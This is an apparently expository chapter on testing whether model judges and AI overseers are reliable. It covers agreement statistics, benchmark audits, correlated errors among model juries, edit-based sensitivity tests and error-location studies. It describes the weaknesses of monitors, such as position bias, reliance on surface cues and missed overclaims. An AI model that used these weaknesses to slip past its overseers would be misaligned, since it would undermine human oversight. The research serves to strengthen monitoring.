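People who trust an overseer usually cite an agreement study, in which researchers ask the overseer to judge items that people have already judged and count how often the verdicts match. A human simulator could match every verdict. Most overseers don't, and their rate of agreement depends on what they are judging and which people they are compared with.

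In the best-known agreement study, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examined whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, could stand in for human judges. They released MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with pairs of chatbot answers. People had picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. MT-Bench is still the most widely used test of model judges, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The usual score is exact match, the share of items on which the model and the person give the same verdict, excluding those that people called ties.

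Raw agreement between model and human verdicts can mislead badly. Suppose ten of 10,000 coding-agent sessions contain misconduct. An overseer that never raises an alarm is useless, but it agrees with a careful human reviewer on 9,990 sessions, or 99.9 per cent.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how far two judges agree beyond what their approval rates alone would produce. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which they agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

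$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose a teacher and an overseer mark the same 100 answers, and each approves 80 of them.

| | Teacher approves | Teacher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Overseer rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But two judges who each approved 80 per cent at random, without reading anything, would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore

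$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The overseer in the example catches only half the answers the teacher rejects. An overseer that approved everything would also match the teacher on 80 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance. The two judges described earlier, one following careful wording and the other checking the content, both scored 90 per cent where chance would give 50, so both have a kappa of 0.8.

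### Twenty datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gathered 20 existing datasets of human judgements, with more than 70,000 items, into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. They had 11 models judge the items, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Where possible, they gave the models the human judges' instructions and told them to choose one of the permitted answers without explaining it. They measured agreement between models and humans with kappa for categorical verdicts and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings match.

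GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, but its results varied greatly between datasets. The last column below shows how closely one person typically agreed with the human judges as a group, for the datasets where Bavaresco and colleagues could estimate this.

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
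| Whether a summary is true to its article | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | Kappa | 0.34 | 0.46 | – |
| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | −0.03 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Quality of worked maths solutions | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.83 | – |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Quality of Chinese–English translations (2023 set) | Correlation | 0.17 | 0.14 | – |

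When judging recipes and summaries, GPT-4o agreed with the human group about as closely as a single person did. On safety, it agreed very poorly. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' safety training. Many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random label. Random labels pull a score towards zero, though, so they can't explain scores well below zero. People also disagreed a good deal about which conversations were safe.

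All the models matched non-experts more closely than experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may go by surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also warn that people and models may sometimes agree because they share the same biases. The models did better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a drawback for overseers, because most of what they judge comes from other models. Asking the models to reason step by step first didn't reliably help.

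### Specialists

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) covers two fields where an ordinary reader may not notice a dangerous answer. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs.

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 64 per cent of the time and with the psychologists' 60 per cent. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time, and the psychologists 72 per cent. If neither answer was generally preferred, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.28 between GPT-4 and the dietitians and 0.5 among the dietitians. If everyone mostly preferred GPT-4o's answers, chance agreement was higher and both kappas were lower.

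Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, but that is only one question out of 25. The results for narrower qualities are even less reliable, because each quality came up only about ten times in each field. For example, the same instruction cut GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists about clarity from 70 to 40 per cent.

The experts' reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to miss problems like this. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted an answer a worried client could take in. GPT-4 wrote its reasons after giving its verdict, so they may not explain the verdict, but its verdicts still differed from the experts'. A current model might well do better.

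### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides MT-Bench, they used RewardBench, which consists of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is correct, not which one people prefer. The researchers switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning, so the results don't cover overseers that write a long chain of thought before judging.

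| Judge | MT-Bench, exact match | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, exact match | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |

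On MT-Bench, exact match was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 models. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance.

Chance can't account for the whole gap on MT-Bench. The labels there are A, B and tie, in roughly equal numbers, so chance agreement is about one third. An agreement of 85 per cent would then give

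$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.78$$

but the reported values are around 0.45. The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items, because exact match leaves out the ties and kappa apparently includes them. Working backwards from its kappa of 0.511, Gemini 3.1 Pro must have matched people on about 67 per cent of all the items. About half of its gap therefore comes from ties and half from chance. Calling one answer better when people see no difference is a real disagreement, but it is a milder fault than picking the worse answer.

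A good record of matching people's preferences is poor evidence that an overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on MT-Bench but far apart on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with people about which answer was better 83 per cent of the time, but on JudgeBench it identified the correct answer only 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 models on MT-Bench and one of the lowest on JudgeBench.

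The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much more encouraging. Both models picked the correct answer on JudgeBench more than 95 per cent of the time, which is hard to do unless their verdicts depend at least partly on correctness. The main worry is that JudgeBench was public before either model came out, so some of its items may have been in their training data.

Norman and colleagues also gave many of the judges the same items several times. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeating its own verdicts, where 1 is complete consistency. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 per cent of JudgeBench pairs. Its consistency was partly due to a bias towards one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker position bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none. Norman and colleagues therefore propose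 a protocol for validating judges that tests repetition and position together.

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of the 21 models. Earlier model judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, so this may be real progress. However, the researchers tested only one set of instructions and caution against assuming that the problem has gone.

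### How six models rated the news

Loru and colleagues' study of news ratings also began as an agreement study. They gave each of the six models the homepage text of 2,286 outlets, one at a time, and asked whether the outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an organisation whose assessors check outlets' accuracy, editorial standards and openness about ownership.

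The models caught between 85 and 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate about reliable outlets, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejecting about a third of them. The models wrongly rejected reliable outlets more often when they were right-leaning than when they were in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues drew equal samples from each political group, so group size doesn't explain the difference.

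They suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, and that the models carry the association over to ordinary conservative journalism. They don't conclude that the models have political preferences. If the suggestion is right, the models use political language as a surface cue and make errors where it is a poor guide to reliability, as behavioural mimicry would predict. An overall agreement figure would hide this, because a model can be right about most outlets and still be systematically unfair to one group.

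Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords explaining its rating and for the words on the page that had decided it. For reliable outlets, the models gave words about transparency and factual reporting, and some stressed "local news". For unreliable outlets, they gave words such as "conspiracy", "deep state" and politicians' names.

The keywords are weak evidence that models judge by word associations. The researchers asked for keywords, so even a judge that had read every page closely and checked its claims would have supplied them. A human fact-checker who found a site full of invented plots might also write "deep state" in her notes. To show that the ratings depend on the words, a study would have to change the words without changing the quality of the reporting.

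Better evidence comes from the test in which the models saw only an outlet's web address. Loru and colleagues scored the ratings with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so the homepage made hardly any difference. This test is also the study's clearest example of epistemia, since the models had nothing to verify and gave plausible ratings anyway. But it suggests that the models relied more on remembered reputations than on word associations. A media expert could also rate a famous newspaper from its address, and she too would have trouble rating a site that opened last week.

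In a second experiment, 50 people without training in the subject rated Italian news sites, and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. Both the people and the agents chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups rated, the people's verdicts had little or no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but also judged many reliable ones to be unreliable.

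The people and the model both put factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues say that the people's choice probably reflects an understanding of the content, while the model's reflects patterns learned in training, but the same choice can't be evidence of understanding in one case and of learned patterns in the other. In their other choices, the people gave more weight to tone and professional writing, while the model gave more weight to who owned the site, as a professional fact-checker would. If anything, the people in this experiment relied more on surface cues than the model did.

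Loru and colleagues are appropriately cautious in the abstract of their published paper, suggesting only that word associations "could influence evaluations". *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, a news item from the lead researcher's institution, Sapienza University, states without that caution that the models work by word associations and not by critical reasoning. Two months later, Quattrociocchi and colleagues still described how models carry out judgement as a central open question.

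### What the human verdict measures

All of these comparisons except JudgeBench use human opinion as the standard. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question that standard using measurement theory, a branch of social science. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Qwen 3 8B has much the same problem when it repeatedly prefers the same position.

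A model's agreement with people is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with one researchers already accept. This agreement means little if the human judgments are poor, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they often are. They cite a review of 20 years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, in which Howcroft and colleagues found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

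Model judges are sometimes asked a different question from the people whose ratings they are tested against. In SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries, the raters judged fluency by asking whether each sentence was well written and grammatical. They compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that used these ratings to test model judges. One gave the model a new definition of fluency and a three-level scale, another gave no definition, and the third used the original definition but confused fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

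Chehbouni and colleagues discuss other kinds of validity that agreement studies mostly don't test. A measure has face validity if its results look plausible, and a fluent rationale makes a verdict look plausible whether or not it is right. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't also pick up some other quality. Hu and colleagues found that model judges often fail this test because they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that ought to follow from what it measures. For an overseer that checks hospital discharge letters, this might mean that patients whose letters it approves suffer fewer medication errors.

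This critique also weakens the evidence against model overseers. If the human verdicts are a poor standard, an overseer that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong, so the low scores for chatbot safety in JUDGE-BENCH count less against GPT-4o than they seem to. Benchmarks with an answer key avoid most of this difficulty, but nobody has one for whether a reply was tactful or an agent was honest.

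### When the second judge is another model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often check one model's verdict with another model or take a majority vote among several. This helps less when the model judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges each approve or reject an answer, and each is wrong with probability *e*. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then the probability that both are wrong is

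$$P(\text{both wrong})=e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

If *e* is 20 per cent and the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both judges are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and about 6 per cent of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If the correlation is 0.7, both are wrong 15 per cent of the time, and about 17 per cent of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. Agreement then reduces the risk of error only from 20 per cent to about 17, but anyone who assumed independence would estimate it at about 6.

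A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for repeated votes by the same model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had each model vote several times on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of paired answers. They estimated correlations between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. Predictions were typically off by about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation.

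Mixing models from different families helps, but not as much as independent errors would. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have with independent errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study in which mixing helped. Verga and colleagues had a panel of smaller models from different families vote on answers. On one set of trivia questions, the panel agreed with human judges more closely than GPT-4 alone did, with a kappa of 0.906 compared with 0.841.

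Models can be expected to share errors because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's output. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that model judges favour answers from their own family, and that this bias is stronger when the judge is closely related to the model that generated the training data. The MatrixReward project has this kind of close relationship, because one Qwen model both trains and grades another.

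### What high agreement establishes

High agreement between an overseer and humans on a large, fresh sample is good evidence that they will also agree on further items of the same kind, however the overseer reaches its verdicts. If an examination board finds that an overseer's verdicts match its examiners' on 95 per cent of 400 randomly chosen scripts, it can expect them to match on roughly 93 to 97 per cent of the rest of that year's scripts. The examiners' marking may be flawed, but the board already relied on it.

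Agreement with human verdicts can rule out some kinds of mimicry. If the more carefully worded answer is the correct one in only 60 per cent of pairs, an overseer that picks the correct answer in 95 per cent can't be relying on careful wording alone. Anyone with the labels can run the same check for length, tone or position, but the check is weak when a cue predicts the labels nearly as well as the overseer does.

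The disagreements are also worth reading carefully. If the overseer keeps catching mistakes that most of the human judges made, it can't be a mere human simulator.

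## Experiments that change what is judged

In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans appeared to count, add, read and recognise musical notes. He answered by tapping his hoof, and his answers nearly always matched the questioner's, so he would have scored very well in a study that measured agreement.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst saw that Hans might have achieved this record either by working out the answers or by picking them up from the questioner. Both explanations predict a correct reply when the questioner knows the answer, as he did at a normal demonstration. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst described how he separated them by changing what the questioner knew. He showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes held so that nobody else could see the number. Hans tapped the correct number in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent of 49 when nobody else did.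 To test addition, the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right, compared with 29 out of 31 once the two men had shared their numbers. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness could not explain the failures.

He then looked for the signal. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question and, without realising it, jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk. In the terms of the Alignment Research Center's report, he was a human simulator, because he reported what the questioner believed.

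Two of the failed tests also show that a controlled test depends on the control working, and that it helps if the people involved don't know which result to expect. The first blinders were too small, and in about a third of the trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. He answered 72 per cent of those correctly, so anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans didn't need to see anybody. Von Osten also believed that the horse could hear him silently thinking the question. He ran his own experiments on this, and Hans answered wrongly 95 per cent of the time when the supposed sound was blocked and never when it wasn't, almost exactly as the theory predicted. The pattern disappeared when Pfungst repeated the tests, so von Osten's expectations had apparently produced it.

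### Invariance and sensitivity

A researcher can test a language model's judgment by editing the item it judges. The verdict should change if the edit changes the property being judged, and otherwise stay the same.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a preprint from August, turn this into two measurements. Write *J*(*x*) for the judge's verdict on item *x*, and *Tx* for the item after edit *T*. Let *T*<sub>I</sub> be a set of edits that preserve the judged property and *T*<sub>C</sub> a set that change it. Invariance *S* and sensitivity *R* are then

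$$S(J)=\Pr_{x,\;T\sim T_{I}}\left[J(x)=J(Tx)\right],\qquad R(J)=\Pr_{x,\;T\sim T_{C}}\left[J(x)\neq J(Tx)\right]$$

*S* is how often the verdict stays the same when it should, and *R* is how often it changes when it should. Most earlier research on bias in model judges, such as tests that swap the order of two answers, measures only *S*.

An overseer that approves everything never changes its verdict, so it scores *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. Any bias test that measures only unwanted changes would give it a perfect score. An overseer that reverses its verdict after any edit scores *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both overseers are useless, but averaging the two scores gives each of them 0.5, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both.

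They also prove that neither probability limits the other. The two probabilities come from separate sets of edited items, so a judge could keep its verdict with any chosen probability on one set and change it with any chosen probability on the other. Such a judge is artificial, since it has to know which kind of edit it is looking at, but the proof shows that no amount of evidence about invariance can guarantee sensitivity.

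It is still useful to compare the two. Suppose a judge changes its verdict with probability *p* after any edit, whatever the edit does. Then

$$S=1-p,\qquad R=p,\qquad S+R=1$$

A judge that responds to the property must do better than this, so its *R* should be well above 1 − *S*, the rate at which harmless edits change its verdicts.

Many overseers give a score, and somebody chooses a cut-off that separates approval from rejection. With a very lenient cut-off, nearly everything passes before and after editing, so *S* is high and *R* is low. Comparing two judges at their existing cut-offs can therefore make the worse one look more sensitive. Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score, applied the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at settings where *S* was at least 0.90.

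### Editing a scientific claim

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the overseer judges whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One of their examples is "The method may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim cover more situations, which they call a change of scope. Deleting "may" makes the claim more definite without widening its scope, which they call a change of strength. Moving "in this basin" to the front of the sentence changes neither. If the evidence supports only the original sentence, an overseer should object to the first two edits and ignore the reordering.

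One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them for problems such as altered facts and changes in length of more than 10 per cent. Three people then judged the effect of each edit. They saw the two sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and said whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. They were not told which sentence had been edited. Using people for this step matters because a model might share the judges' blind spots. The majority verdict matched the intention for 246 of the 288 pairs meant to differ in scope or strength. Only 96 of the 190 control pairs, meant to make the same claim, remained in the study.

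The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. They almost always ignored harmless edits (average *S* = 0.945), but they also ignored about two thirds of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad (average *R* = 0.319).

| Judge | Invariance (*S*) | Sensitivity (*R*) | *R*, scope edits | *R*, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
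| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Even so, harmful edits changed the judges' verdicts nearly six times as often as harmless ones, which changed them 5.5 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed six times as many of the harmful edits as Llama 4 Scout, so the average across the seven models is a poor guide to any particular overseer. None of the seven was among the strongest models available in August 2026, and a stronger one might do much better.

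Every judge was more sensitive to scope than to strength, though Llama 4 Scout by only 0.003. The averages were 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121. Before measuring anything, Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The actual gap was above that threshold but far smaller than they expected. Sensitivity differs more between individual kinds of edit than between the two groups.

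| Edit | What it changes | Pairs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Neither | 22 | 8.4% |
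| Change the formatting | Neither | 20 | 2.9% |

The judges noticed deleted conditions more often than added intensifiers. Chen and colleagues had expected judges to overlook whatever is missing from a text, since a deleted "may" leaves nothing on the page to object to, but this can't fully explain the results. Separating words that state what a claim covers from words that mark certainty or degree accounts for more of the variation (50 per cent against 40). They chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

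The high invariance score is also somewhat suspect because it covers formatting, formality and word order but not length, the surface cue that researchers have worried about most. The controls originally included two edits meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but Chen and colleagues dropped them because the human annotators couldn't agree whether the claim stayed the same. Early padding such as "as is often observed" had added a new claim. Even after they fixed that, one annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence said about it.

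The experiment is also limited to one judged property, in English. Chen and colleagues count four domains but don't give separate results for each. The requirement that *S* be at least 0.90 is a choice, and a laxer threshold could well have produced a higher *R*. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers report that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but they later acknowledge that they haven't measured this.

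### What the benchmark labels reward

Chen and colleagues argue that judges who miss so many changes still do well in agreement studies partly because of the benchmarks. They built simple predictors that had no access to a text's meaning in any ordinary sense. One used only the text's length, another counted things such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and another used short strings of letters. They trained the predictors on part of a benchmark's labels and tested them on the rest.

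They audited five public sets, four of which ask which of two answers is better. Guessing would get half of those pairs right. The predictors got 54.7 per cent on RM-Bench, 62.4 per cent on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 per cent on MT-Bench. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually and has no comparable figure, so the preprint's claim that surface form reproduces 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five sets is based on only four of them.

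RewardBench was designed so that preferred answers weren't generally the longer ones and a model couldn't succeed by favouring length. This correction went too far, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance because it includes each answer in three styles and compares answers across styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

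An overseer's agreement score should be compared with these figures. In the audit of 21 judges by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on about 85 per cent of MT-Bench pairs, which is 35 percentage points better than guessing but only about 18 better than a predictor that doesn't use meaning. Chen and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that high agreement is not evidence of valid evaluation. An overseer that beats the predictors by 18 points must be using information that they don't use, and unlike them it wasn't trained on that benchmark's labels for this task. The predictors' success also doesn't prove that the labels are bad. People may prefer longer answers because they are long, or because a good answer to an open-ended question often needs more room.

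The problem is much worse for some label sets. On a dataset that some of the same researchers had built, where each label came from how the text was generated, the predictors were right 99.6 per cent of the time. An overseer could score almost perfectly on that dataset without assessing the property it was meant to judge.

### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct explanation of a concept is good evidence that a person can apply it, but not that a model can. Asking an overseer to explain the property it judges might be an easier check, but a model that can explain exactly what overclaiming means may still fail to recognise a claim that goes too far.

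Mancoridis and colleagues point out that an exam never tests everything. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly assumes that the pupil can also recognise one. This is reasonable because people misunderstand haiku in only a few predictable ways. For example, somebody may think the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and a question about that line will reveal the mistake. They use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding of a concept.

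More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept says of every relevant text whether it is a valid use of the concept. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F<sub>h</sub>* the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone *K* is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^{*}(x)\ \text{for all }x\in K\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^{*}$$

The inference depends on *f* being in *F<sub>h</sub>*. A model may misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, and so answer every question in *K* correctly but get other questions about the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding.

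In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it supplies one that doesn't rhyme. It correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme when asked.

To see how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. In the classification task, the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The researchers published this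 as a failure rate of 55 per cent because they doubled the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would count as 100 per cent failure.

The 27 per cent figure for classification matters most here, because classification is the task closest to an overseer's job. The generation results are less relevant, since many people can judge work they couldn't produce. Performance also varied between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23 per cent of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, classified examples slightly better than the others but was among the worst at editing.

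In a different test, each model had to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. But when the models wrote and answered their own exam questions and then graded the answers, o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time. So self-consistency on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

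Mancoridis and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a definition alone is too weak a test, and that even with people we would want to see a few applications. They therefore also required some correct classifications, but this made further success only modestly more likely. They answer the second objection, that people might fail the same tasks, by showing mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Human scores on the whole set would be a better answer, particularly for the psychology questions, where the right answers depend on experts' opinions of Reddit posts.

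The claim about people is also a little generous. Turing's examiners asked follow-up questions because candidates can learn a definition parrot fashion. If so, people and models differ only in degree. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to current models without repeating the tests. The method still applies, because finding out whether an overseer can apply a criterion requires giving it cases to judge.

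### Noticing an error and finding it

Mistakes in mathematics are clearer than overclaiming, which is partly a matter of degree, or psychological biases, which experts can disagree about. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, started with 450 step-by-step solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. They had a model replace one step near the middle with a plausible version that didn't follow from the earlier steps, for instance by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". They call this a test of faithfulness, but it concerns the logic of a written solution, not whether the text reports how a model reached its answer.

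The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. In one experiment, they saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to give the number of the faulty step or say there wasn't one.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: faulty steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
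| Single step: sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: faulty solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

The judges flagged around 90 per cent of the faulty solutions but found the exact step containing the error in only 56 to 68 per cent. Mittal and Arike rightly conclude that judges are better at detecting an error than at locating it. But the detection rates overstate how well the judges detect errors, because the judges also flagged 40 to 55 per cent of the solutions with no planted error. Some of those flags may have been right, if the human labellers missed something, but it is unlikely that so many were.

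A rough correction is possible. Suppose a judge notices the planted error with probability *q*, and when it doesn't, it raises an alarm as often as it would for a sound solution. If *d* is the share of faulty solutions it flags and *f* the share of sound ones, then

$$d=q+(1-q)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{d-f}{1-f}$$

For o4-mini this gives 90 per cent, and for the other two judges about 76 and 77 per cent. The gap between noticing an error and locating it then shrinks from 26–33 percentage points to about 20. Part of the remaining gap may arise because judges report the first step that looks odd. All three tended to name a step slightly too early, and when they flagged an error, the step they named was within two steps of it about 80 per cent of the time.

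The location of the error matters because a judge can correctly call a solution faulty by accident. If it rejects a solution because of step 4 when the error is in step 9, its verdict counts as correct even though it found no real error. A human reviewer who receives that verdict may check step 4, find nothing wrong, and dismiss it.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70 per cent of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, given the original solution and a list of the missing steps, gave an average of 2.2. Because these reference scores came from a model, they show that the judges were less strict than a better-informed model, but not exactly how strict they should have been. A skilled mathematician may also consider some of the deleted steps too obvious to write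 out.

### Why a verdict might not change

An overseer that fails one of these tests may have no grasp of the judged property. A judge with no grasp should react to harmful and harmless edits at the same rate, but all seven judges of scientific claims reacted more often to the harmful ones. Even Llama 4 Scout changed about 23 of 246 verdicts (9%) after harmful edits and 2 of 96 (2%) after harmless ones.

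That doesn't quite establish comprehension, because a verdict can change for the wrong reason. A judge that distrusts words such as "all" and "always" would catch many strengthened quantifiers, but it would also reject "all the samples contained water" when all of them did. Chen and colleagues warned their human annotators not to treat every general statement as an overclaim, and noted that labels with this mistake would make judges with the same habit look more sensitive than they were. A better test would include broad claims that the evidence fully supports. Similarly, Mittal and Arike found that o4-mini caught a larger share of the errors in steps with many mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words. It may check equations properly but accept prose because it sounds right.

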